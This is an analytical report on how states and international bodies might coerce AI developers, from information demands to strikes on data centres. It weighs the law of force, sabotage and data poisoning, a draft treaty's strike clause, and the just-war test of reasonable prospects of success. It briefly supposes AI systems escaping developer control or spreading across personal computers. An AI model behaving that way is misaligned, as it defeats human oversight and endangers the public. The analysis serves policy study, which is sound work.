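# External enforcement against AI developers and deployments, and how to judge whether it succeeds

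## What an external enforcement action is

An external enforcement action against artificial intelligence (AI) is a coercive step that a state or an international body takes to stop or prevent harm from an AI developer's work or products. It can range from a letter demanding documents to an air strike on a data centre. Much of the practice dates from 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In August the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, gained the power to investigate and fine makers of general-purpose AI models.

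### Where the definition begins and ends

The definition requires an outside actor with public power, coercion, and the aim of halting or preventing harm. Each requirement excludes something that can look similar.

A developer that suspends its own training run after a bad safety test is pausing voluntarily, which is not enforcement. The distinction is less clear when a regulator is involved. Under the EU's AI Act, a company in talks with the Commission may offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). It seems right to count that decision as enforcement, even though the company wrote the terms, because the company can no longer withdraw from them.

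A private lawsuit is coercive because courts can compel the defendant, but the plaintiff holds no public power. The plaintiff picks the defendant, asks for a remedy that suits the plaintiff, and can settle or drop the case at any time. Routine licensing uses public power but isn't aimed at a particular harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses proposals to require a licence from anyone who wants to use a large amount of computing power for AI. Such a licence would apply to every applicant, dangerous or harmless, much as a building permit does. Officials would be taking an enforcement action if they revoked a licence because they feared what a particular developer was about to do.

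A sensible test of whether a request for information is coercive is whether a company can be penalised for not answering it. If it can, the request is the mildest form of enforcement. In late August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, sent its first formal questions to developers. *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama) reports that more than thirty companies received them. The questions were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The word "simple" has a legal meaning in part of the EU AI Act. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) explains that, for certain AI systems the Office supervises directly, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request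 but risks a fine if it answers falsely. For the underlying models, the Commission can demand documents, and a provider that fails to respond faces a fine, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes.

The aim is the hardest part to apply, because states use the same tools for other ends. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of such export controls as slowing rivals' technological progress, above all in military capabilities. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies getting around those controls by renting chips abroad. It gave data centres that already supplied them with large amounts of computing power 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments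 to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by stopping server deliveries to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times story in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The rule is a trade measure, even though it feels like enforcement to a cloud company in Malaysia. Its stated aim was to deny China computing power, and it did not rest on a finding that a developer's model was about to do harm. It is still useful to study because it shows how well a cutoff holds.

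An action's legal label doesn't settle whether it is enforcement either. The June order against Anthropic also rested on export-control law, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of that law against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). That order looks like enforcement, as far as anyone can tell. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the officials' letter gave no specific details of their concern. When officials don't state an action's aim, it is hard to classify that aim and even harder to check it against results.

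A state that bombs a data centre to weaken an enemy's army or economy is fighting a war, whatever the data centre contains. This report therefore treats the March 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf as evidence of how physical attack affects computing, not as examples of enforcement.

### What there is to act on

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model. Deployment means making the trained model available for use, for instance as a chatbot. Engineers call running the model "inference".

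Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips that mostly sit in data centres. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it performs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required US developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that size as of February 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. Because data centres hold chips of different makes and ages, analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. For example, ten thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 come to 20,000 H100-equivalents.

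A rough calculation relates megawatts to operations. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming the chips achieve 40 per cent of that rate in practice, the cluster would take about 145 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

An outside authority can act against the company, which has bank accounts and a legal duty to obey, or against its staff, whom a government can question or bar from certain work. It can also target the weights, the running service, the chips, the buildings and the electricity supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers most of these in its list of ways to stop AI work, which includes tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, keeping track of key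 researchers and, in a dire emergency, shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

### Stopping training and stopping a deployment

Suppose a developer is training a model on that 20,000-chip cluster, in one building, and in the third month a government decides the work is too dangerous to continue. Officials can end the run at once by ordering the company to stop or having the power cut. The company probably still has copies of the half-trained weights and could resume elsewhere, but it would need another cluster of similar size. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with budgets in the billions have waited months or years for large chip orders.

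Now suppose the government decides a year later, when the model is finished and millions of people use it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so the building that trained the model could run some five hundred copies, and the company may have spread them over data centres in several countries. An order to the company still works because the company controls the servers, but it stops working once somebody has published or stolen the weights. Anyone with the file can then run the model without the developer's help and, at a small fraction of the original cost, retrain it slightly to remove its safety limits. Barnett and colleagues consider the worst case, an AI system that spreads on its own. They think shutting it down would be technically fairly straightforward if it stayed inside data centres, but that it is unclear whether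 anyone could do so if it had reached large numbers of personal computers.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment are not enough, because finding every copy of a model is difficult and because harm need not grow with the size of the deployment. For example, one user with one copy could obtain the design of a dangerous pathogen and pass it on. A developer can also run a powerful model internally without releasing it, and an order against a public service would not affect that use. These are good reasons to act early, but an authority that intervenes during training has to rely on a forecast of how the model will behave, because the finished model does not exist yet.

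### The instruments

The table runs from the mildest instrument to the most forceful.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it touches | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | A regulator with authority over the company | Records, staff time, sometimes trade secrets | Easy to drop, but disclosed secrets stay disclosed |
| Fine | A regulator or court | The company's money | Fully, by repayment |
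| Withdrawal order | A regulator or ministry with authority over the provider | The running service | Quickly, while the company keeps the weights |
| Compute cutoff | States with power over chip makers, cloud providers or electricity | New chips, rented computing, power | The state can lift it; lost training time does not come back |
| Seizure | Police and courts at home; abroad, a cooperating state or armed force | Chips, servers, stored data | Partly: hardware can go back, though it ages fast |
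| Sabotage | Intelligence services and armed forces, usually in secret | Software, cooling, power, a training run in progress | Varies: backups restore data, while broken machines need replacing |
| Military strike | Armed forces | Buildings, chips, power, people nearby | Rebuilding takes months or years; deaths are final |

Among the milder enforcement actions, the EU has the most explicit series of escalating steps. Christoph describes how the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and then call for measures as severe as withdrawing the model from the market. The law uses the word "request" for this last power, but Christoph reads it as a power to require. It is backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would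 exceed 9 billion euros.

More forceful actions are not always more effective. A company that obeys an order can take a service offline the same day, as Anthropic did in June, whereas a missile that destroys one of twelve data centres may leave the service running from the other eleven. Milder actions are also easier to reverse if they prove mistaken. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted its controls and that the models were back, less than three weeks after the order. The actions in the lower half of the table cannot be reversed so quickly. States might still use them against a rival power whose companies will not obey foreign regulators. Barnett and colleagues summarise one published strategy, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which governments deter each other from building destabilising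 AI by threatening sabotage.

### Why compute is the favoured target

Most proposals for stopping AI work from outside target compute, because of four properties that Sastry and colleagues identify. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster draws tens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Model weights are nearly the opposite. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which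 a ten-gigabit line can transfer in about thirteen minutes. The copy fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the owner may never notice because the original file is still there. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as highly concentrated too, presumably because few organisations can produce a leading one, but this helps an authority only until a copy gets out.

Enforcement through compute also has limits. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and an official who finds one still cannot tell from outside which model runs there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Chinese companies were doing this in Southeast Asia before the November rule. Small specialised models need little compute, and some could be dangerous.

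An authority that uses any of these instruments should have some reason to expect that it will achieve its aim, a condition that the ethics of war calls reasonable prospects of success. The right to act therefore depends partly on what anyone can find out about results, so two questions have to be answered together: whether outsiders may act against a developer, often a private company in another country, and how anyone would know that the action worked.

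## When a state or international body may act across borders

A government has wide power over AI developers on its own territory and very little over those elsewhere. In the June order against Anthropic, the US government acted as the company's home state, and it could have gone to court if the company had refused. A foreign government with the same worries can't send officials to San Francisco to switch off a server, because that would violate US sovereignty, however good the reasons. It can use what it controls, such as access to its market and its exports, or try to persuade the UN Security Council to act.

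### What each authority can do

The simplest way for a foreign state to act is through its own market. The EU can fine a Californian company or ban its model because the company sells in Europe, although the ban applies only within the EU. A state can also stop exporting chips or refuse visas to a company's staff. Lawyers call these measures retorsion, meaning that they are unfriendly but break no legal obligation. A government doesn't have to justify them unless it has promised otherwise, for instance in a trade treaty.

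Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty promise to supply chip-making parts, but are lawful as a response to another state's earlier breach. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds little debate about an injured state's right to take them and traces the practice back to the 1800s. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, keep its response in proportion to the injury, choose reversible steps where it can, and stop once the breach ends. It may not use force. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a legal exercise from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, a hacked state asks its allies to impose travel bans and asset freezes on the individual hackers and to take countermeasures against the state behind them.

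The condition that is hard to apply to AI is the earlier breach, because a state must have committed it and most developers are companies. A government is responsible for what a company does on its instructions, and for its own failure to control a company when it had a duty to do so, but not for everything that happens inside its borders. So a state that fears a private laboratory abroad has to identify something the other government did wrong.

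The Security Council has more power than any single state. Under the United Nations Charter it can declare a situation a threat to the peace (Article 39), order members to cut economic relations or communications with a country (Article 41) and, where that would be inadequate, authorise force (Article 42). Members must carry out its decisions. The Council needn't wait for an attack, so it could in principle order every country to stop selling chips to a state that hosts a reckless developer, or authorise a strike on a data centre that no state could lawfully bomb on its own.

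A Security Council decision to take enforcement action needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but that rule doesn't cover enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council could therefore probably act only against a developer in a country that is neither a permanent member nor protected by one. Article 53 also bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, though lawyers generally take "enforcement action" there to mean force rather than sanctions.

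### Force against a training run

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024): the other state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force. Because the prohibition also covers threats, threatening sabotage is unlawful if the sabotage itself would be unlawful force. This is a difficulty for the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which relies on the prospect of "preventive sabotage".

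A state that feared an attack would invoke the exception for self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally and conclude that a state must wait until it is attacked. Others think that an older customary right survives alongside the Charter and allows a state to use force when an attack is imminent.

The usual test for that older right comes from the burning of the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. American sympathisers were using the ship to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States, drove off the crew and set it on fire. In the diplomatic argument that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time to deliberate. The Nuremberg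 Tribunal reaffirmed the test after the Second World War. The test separates pre-emptive action, against an imminent attack, from preventive action, against a capability that might eventually lead to one. Most scholars regard preventive war as aggression.

In the earlier example, a 20,000-chip cluster needs about 145 days for a very large training run. If a neighbouring state learns of the run on day 60 and concludes that the finished model could cripple its power grid, it may not use force on the literal reading of Article 51, because nobody has attacked it. A strike would also fail the *Caroline* test. The run has 85 days left, the developer will then need to test the model, and the rival government may never decide to use it against anyone. The neighbour has time to negotiate, go to the Security Council and protect its grid, so a strike on day 60 would be preventive. The case for pre-emption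 would be much stronger if the rival had finished the model and was hours from launching it against the grid, with damage on the scale of a bombing raid.

Corn and Jensen considered a similar case, whether China's AI development could justify American self-defence, and concluded that it was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. They had in mind the strategic competition of the early 2020s, not an AI system that might escape its developers' control. Still, their reasoning doesn't depend on how capable the model is, because building something dangerous is a different act from attacking with it.

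The best opposing argument relies on a view held by some lawyers, that an attack is imminent once the victim has reached its last chance to stop it, even if the attack is some way off. Weights are easy to copy, so a state might argue that its last chance comes before training ends. This is a reasonable account of when to act against a coming attack, but the state would still need evidence that an attack is coming. Without such evidence, the same argument would permit a strike on nearly any secret weapons programme. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would loosen the test so that states could act against threats of grave force that are not yet imminent. However, they are writing about AI systems that would authorise the defensive action, not about a rival's training run, and they describe their own position as highly provocative.

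AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* goes further, claiming that a state pursuing dominance through artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, can be considered to commit an act of war. It is replying to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who called threats to sabotage ASI projects "unilateral and coercive". A government facing permanent subordination might feel attacked, but the UN Charter doesn't use the category "act of war". For self-defence it requires an armed attack, and a bid for dominance isn't one, any more than a naval building programme is. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), argues that the Charter and the laws of war barely regulate military preparations in peacetime, including military AI. He considers this a serious defect, and he may well be right. Until it is fixed, a state that builds a dangerous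 system mostly breaks no general rule on force, so its neighbours have no breach to respond to.

### Sabotage below the threshold of force

A government that can't bomb a rival's AI project might hack it instead. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, the secret corruption of a rival's training data, is unlikely to count as a use of force. Whether a cyber operation counts depends mostly on its physical effects. Malware that ruined a few weeks of training probably wouldn't, while malware that wrecked the cooling system and burned out thousands of chips might. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to Corn and Jensen, many lawyers think it was a use of force, but no state has formally said so.

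The principle of non-intervention applies even to acts that fall short of force. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has held that an act breaches the principle if it is coercive and concerns matters that the other state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. Corn and Jensen treat the saboteur's purpose as decisive. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, that might be unlawful coercion, but carefully designed operations that merely slowed a programme might not be. They stress that there is little state practice to go on.

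Their lenient conclusion seems sound for small delays but weak for full enforcement. A state that sabotages a training run to stop it is trying to make the other government's decision for it, which looks a lot like coercion. Some governments, including France, go further and regard a damaging cyber operation on their territory as a violation of sovereignty even when it coerces nobody. Britain has rejected that view, so a saboteur can't know in advance which rule others will apply.

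If the sabotage is unlawful, the state behind it needs a legal excuse. It could claim the sabotage was a countermeasure if the rival had broken the law first, but Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases AI research is not a prohibited intervention against anyone. Even if there were a breach, it is uncertain which states could respond. A state that was not itself injured has a weaker claim to do so, though opinion on this is changing. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, record that Schmitt argued against countermeasures by groups of states in 2014 and has since changed his mind, partly after talks with officials. *Countermeasures of Others* (2024) reports that states already cooperate on sanctions over breaches of obligations owed to everybody, while joint countermeasures are a more recent idea that came up in the dispute over giving seized Russian assets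 to Ukraine.

The remaining excuse is the plea of necessity, which requires no earlier wrong by the other side. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have helped to cause the situation. The plea doesn't excuse aggression. A common example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off England in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck in international waters to burn off the oil, and no government protested. Necessity would be much harder to justify for action against a working data centre inside another country.

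A distant peril can count as "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1997, though it rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project on the Danube. A state that sabotaged a training run would have to meet the same standard. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that most experts who warn of human extinction from AI don't claim a high probability, but regard the risk as unclear and too serious to ignore. That is a good reason for caution, but it falls well short of the Court's standard. A state racing to build similar systems would also struggle to show that it hadn't contributed to the danger.

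### Whether a duty at home gives a right abroad

Druzin and colleagues think that the same uncertainty already creates a legal duty. They rely on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection when delay could cause irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law. Human rights law also obliges states to take active steps to protect life. They conclude that together these rules require states to regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precise content of the precautionary principle. This is the weakest part of their case, because a government could accept the principle for fisheries but deny that it governs software.

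If they are right, a state that lets a reckless developer carry on breaches its duty. The earlier cases involved no such breach. How other states may respond depends on whether the duty is owed to the state's own population or to all states. According to Alternatives Humanitaires, a journal on humanitarian work, when a state breaches an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, states other than the injured one may take legal action. Protecting humanity from extinction would be a natural candidate for such an obligation, though no court has held that it is one.

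Even then the right to respond would be narrow. Other states could demand that the government regulate the developer, and perhaps bring a case where a court has jurisdiction. They might take joint countermeasures if the newer view prevails. None of this would allow them to use force, because countermeasures must be non-violent whatever the breach. The government's duty to regulate therefore gives other states a legal complaint against it and, at most, a right to apply non-violent pressure.

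The duty may be more useful within a state's own borders. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on cyber operations and other hostile acts below the level of force, opposes relabelling such acts as uses of force merely to close a gap in the law. It proposes that states meet their existing duties by regulating the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Governments could require these companies to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. If a dangerous developer rents chips in Malaysia, Malaysia can cut it off under its own law, and no other state has to act across a border.

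### The responsibility to protect

Supporters of intervention sometimes appeal to the responsibility to protect, the idea that a state which fails to protect its people can't invoke sovereignty to rule out intervention. The doctrine grew out of the 1990s, when the world failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. An international commission set up by Canada proposed it in 2001, including the condition that an intervention have reasonable prospects of success, which is central to later chapters.

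Heads of government endorsed a narrower version at the UN's World Summit in 2005. Paragraph 138 of the Summit Outcome commits each state to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, states declare that they are prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, case by case, when peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are manifestly failing to protect their people. In 2011 the Council invoked Libya's responsibility to protect its population when it authorised force there. The doctrine gave states no new right to act without the Council, so any permanent member can still veto such action.

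Most of the harms feared from AI fall outside the four crimes. A model that helps a criminal design a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, could kill enormous numbers of people without any government intending an atrocity. The drafting history also counts against stretching the doctrine to cover these harms, because the 2001 commission included overwhelming natural and environmental catastrophes and governments left them out four years later. The doctrine could apply if a government used AI to commit one of the crimes, for example by having a surveillance system identify members of an ethnic group for expulsion. The Council could then order a compute cutoff, but its basis for acting would be the ethnic cleansing, whatever tools the government used.

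### Article XII: a treaty right to strike

The boldest proposal is to create a new power by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and monitors chips. Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers what members may do when somebody ignores the limits.

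The trigger is credible evidence that anyone, government or not, is trying to build or deploy ASI in breach of the agreement, or is about to start. The actor needn't have signed the agreement. Members don't have to prove that the actor is aiming for ASI, which would normally be hard, because the draft tells them to assume this of any unauthorised development beyond the agreed training limits. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass in about 35 hours. The authors estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that much compute. A company training an ordinary commercial chatbot could therefore meet the trigger without any intention of building ASI.

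The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", and each member judges it alone. A member therefore needs nobody's prior approval to attack a suspicious site, even though inspecting the same site at short notice requires the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.

The draft describes protective action as a last resort. A member should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but the draft waives these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because it justifies the whole power by the speed of the threat, a government that wanted to act quickly would usually find it easy to claim the exception.

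Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware or its supporting facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate. Members must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not use an action as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and must publish a statement of their purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

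The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or require the offender to give up AI hardware. But the Council takes proactive decisions by consensus. If a finding of misuse counts as a proactive decision, the United States and China could each block findings against their own strikes. The review would then restrain smaller members more than the two most able to strike.

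An earlier version, published in September 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the website for MIRI's book on superintelligence, has the same trigger, prior steps and list of measures. Its review process differs in that the Executive Council would also report to a conference of all the parties. The November version drops that report, which was the only point at which states outside the Council would have had a right to learn the result. It also replaces "shall" with the present tense in several places, so protective actions "are preceded" rather than "shall be preceded" by milder measures. The change may be only stylistic, but treaty lawyers usually read "shall" as marking an obligation.

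### Whether self-defence covers it

Article XII justifies the strikes it permits as self-defence. According to its opening paragraph, ASI developed anywhere would threaten every party, and states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and long precedent. Because the threat would be so large and fast, defending against it may require pre-emptive action.

Members could accept the claim about the threat among themselves. The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which makes the danger almost true by definition. It is still an open question whether a particular training run would produce ASI, and for that the draft relies on its presumption about aims. A state outside the agreement has not accepted the definition or the presumption.

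The appeal to Article 51 overlooks its requirement of an armed attack. That requirement is harder to meet here than in the case of a hostile rival, because Scher and colleagues worry chiefly about an AI system that its own developers can't control. Losing control would be an accident. The state hosting the laboratory might have been reckless, but it would have attacked nobody and would probably be among the victims. The law's rules on dangerous accidents are mostly duties to prevent them and compensate for them, and they don't give neighbouring states a right to bomb the site in advance.

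The point about speed repeats the last-chance argument, and it can't make up for the absence of an attack. Calling the action "pre-emptive" doesn't help either, because action against a training run that has barely started, or one that someone only intends to start, would be preventive in the ordinary legal sense.

Some of the precedents that Scher and colleagues offer support action through the UN Security Council, which imposed the sanctions on Iran and those on North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The others, Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, show that powerful states sometimes attack programmes they fear, but not that the attacks were lawful. An older case suggests that such attacks are unlawful. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear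 violation of the UN Charter.

For states that signed, consent could justify some actions that self-defence can't, because a member would have agreed in advance that others may seize or destroy its illegal clusters. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects when the action takes place. The draft also keeps a state exposed to protective action after it has withdrawn, which makes consent even harder to rely on.

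The argument fails for states that never signed. A treaty doesn't bind outsiders, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties as a UN member override its other agreements. Coalition members could promise not to call their own strikes aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a country outside the coalition. If a member bombed that country's data centre, the country could claim an armed attack and invoke Article 51 itself, along with any allies willing to help. A commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised much the same objection, saying they knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-signatory unless it has attacked a member first.

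The coalition would have a better legal route through the Security Council. If Washington and Beijing agreed on such a treaty, two of the five possible vetoes would be gone. They could ask the Council to declare unmonitored development of this kind a threat to the peace and to authorise enforcement, which would bind every UN member, whether or not it had signed the treaty. Article XII mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of the milder steps that a member may try first and can skip when time is short. Britain, France or Russia might still veto the request, which would leave the coalition in the same legal position as before.

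Scher and colleagues recognise that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken. They make this one explicit because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think a government is more likely to hold back if it knows what will follow. Writing the power down also lets them attach limits to it. Both are fair reasons, and a published rule is probably better than a secret understanding between two great powers. But a state with other motives can also cite the text to justify an action, relying on its own reading of the evidence. Article XII requires an action to be necessary and proportionate, but does not separately require it to be likely to work.

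## The requirement of reasonable prospects of success

A coercive action has reasonable prospects of success if, judged beforehand, it has a good enough chance of achieving the aim that justifies it. Article XII doesn't mention this requirement. Some philosophers would consider the omission harmless, because an action that is almost sure to fail can't be proportionate anyway. Others think the requirement adds something that proportionality doesn't cover. The dispute matters for AI because many of the available actions would only slightly reduce a very large danger.

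### From the theologians to the United Nations

The requirement was a late addition to just war theory, a long tradition of thinking about when war is morally permissible. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas required only proper authority, a just cause and a right intention. In the sixteenth, Cardinal Cajetan held that a ruler who starts a war should be morally certain of winning it. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez, in a treatise published in 1621, thought this too strict, because rulers almost never have such certainty and a weak ruler could never make war on a strong one. He required roughly even odds or better for a war of choice and accepted worse odds in self-defence.

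Modern writers word this requirement in several ways. *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?* cites the scholar Frances Harbour, who treats "chance", "hope", "prospect" and "likelihood" as expressing the same notion. In ordinary English these words differ a good deal. A patient with a one-in-fifty chance of recovery has some hope but is unlikely to recover.

The best-known version for action across borders is in *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which Canada set up after Kosovo. The report lists six criteria for military intervention: right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects. The last requires that force have a reasonable chance of "halting or averting the atrocities or suffering that triggered the intervention", and that the consequences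 of acting are not likely to be worse than those of doing nothing. The commission adds that an intervention can't be justified if it sets off a larger conflict, and it accepts that some people therefore can't be rescued.

This wording ties success to the harm that prompted the action. A government that bombs a data centre to stop a dangerous training run, and fails to stop it, can't claim that it succeeded by showing resolve. The commission was writing about mass killing and ethnic cleansing, not AI. But its co-chairs, who finished their foreword just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought the same principles applied to military action against terrorists, so they evidently didn't think the principles were limited to one kind of emergency.

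Three years later, a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan took up the commission's ideas. The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005) lists the panel's five criteria, the last of which is "balance of consequences". An article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes that criterion as a reasonable chance of success. Both descriptions are fair, because the panel kept the commission's two tests under a new heading. The panel also widened the aim of force from stopping atrocities to meeting "the threat in question", which could be any threat serious enough to justify force, so its version applies more easily to a reckless AI developer.

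Governments left the criteria out of the 2005 Summit Outcome. Lang (2024) points out in *Against the Odds* that the requirement of reasonable prospects of success isn't part of the international law on the use of force either. A state that unlawfully bombs a foreign data centre breaks the UN Charter, and having no hope of success doesn't add to the violation. The requirement is a moral and political standard, and it matters most where the law permits an action or where a treaty like MIRI's would newly permit one.

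### How it differs from the neighbouring conditions

Suppose a company abroad runs a dangerous model from twelve data centres. Bombing only one would have poor prospects of success. Bombing all twelve might end the service, but it would be disproportionate if the bombs would kill more people than the model was likely to harm. Even a proportionate attack on all twelve would be unnecessary if the host government was willing to cut off their power. Last resort is the same idea as necessity, applied to the decision to use force at all. The commission requires only that a government have reasonable grounds for thinking that the milder steps it hasn't tried would have failed.

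Different authors use these terms differently. The commission uses "proportional means" to require the minimum force needed, which philosophers usually call necessity. It places the comparison with doing nothing under reasonable prospects, though that comparison is close to what philosophers call proportionality. A treaty that uses only the words "necessary and proportionate" may therefore require more or less than its signatories think.

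Chances of success also affect necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who can kill an attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10 per cent chance. Most people would say the killing is necessary, but many would change their minds if breaking the arm offered a 70 per cent chance. But *The Limits of Self-Defense* gives a case in which the victim should choose the less reliable option, which harms only the attackers. The other option is certain to protect the victim and leaves the attackers unharmed, but it kills an innocent bystander. By the same reasoning, a government might have to choose a chip embargo with a fair chance of stopping a project over an air strike with a better chance, because the strike would kill technicians and neighbours.

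The main philosophical dispute is whether reasonable prospects of success is a separate condition at all. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats it as part of proportionality, because if a war has little chance of achieving anything, the destruction it causes is out of proportion to its expected benefits. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, agrees that a low chance of success usually makes a war disproportionate, but notes that fighting may occasionally still be the best option available, in which case the war is permissible and the requirement is irrelevant.

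In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), Suzanne Uniacke argues that the requirement applies to war, although it doesn't apply in the same way to a person defending herself. She traces the difference to the nature of political authority. Individuals who fight hopelessly risk mostly their own lives, whereas a government commits the lives of people it is supposed to protect. Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018) quotes her as saying that even individual defenders must believe their force can fend off the threat "to some extent". In a later reply to the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Uniacke adds that conditions meant to guide decisions shouldn't merge morally distinct considerations.

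Hurka and Lazar seem right about the logic. If the estimates are honest and complete, the tests of proportionality and necessity already take an action's chances of success into account. But Uniacke is more persuasive about how governments decide. A minister who hears that a rival's AI project might kill millions will find nearly any response proportionate, and may never ask the engineers whether the proposed response would stop the project. Treating the prospects of success as a separate question makes someone responsible for answering it.

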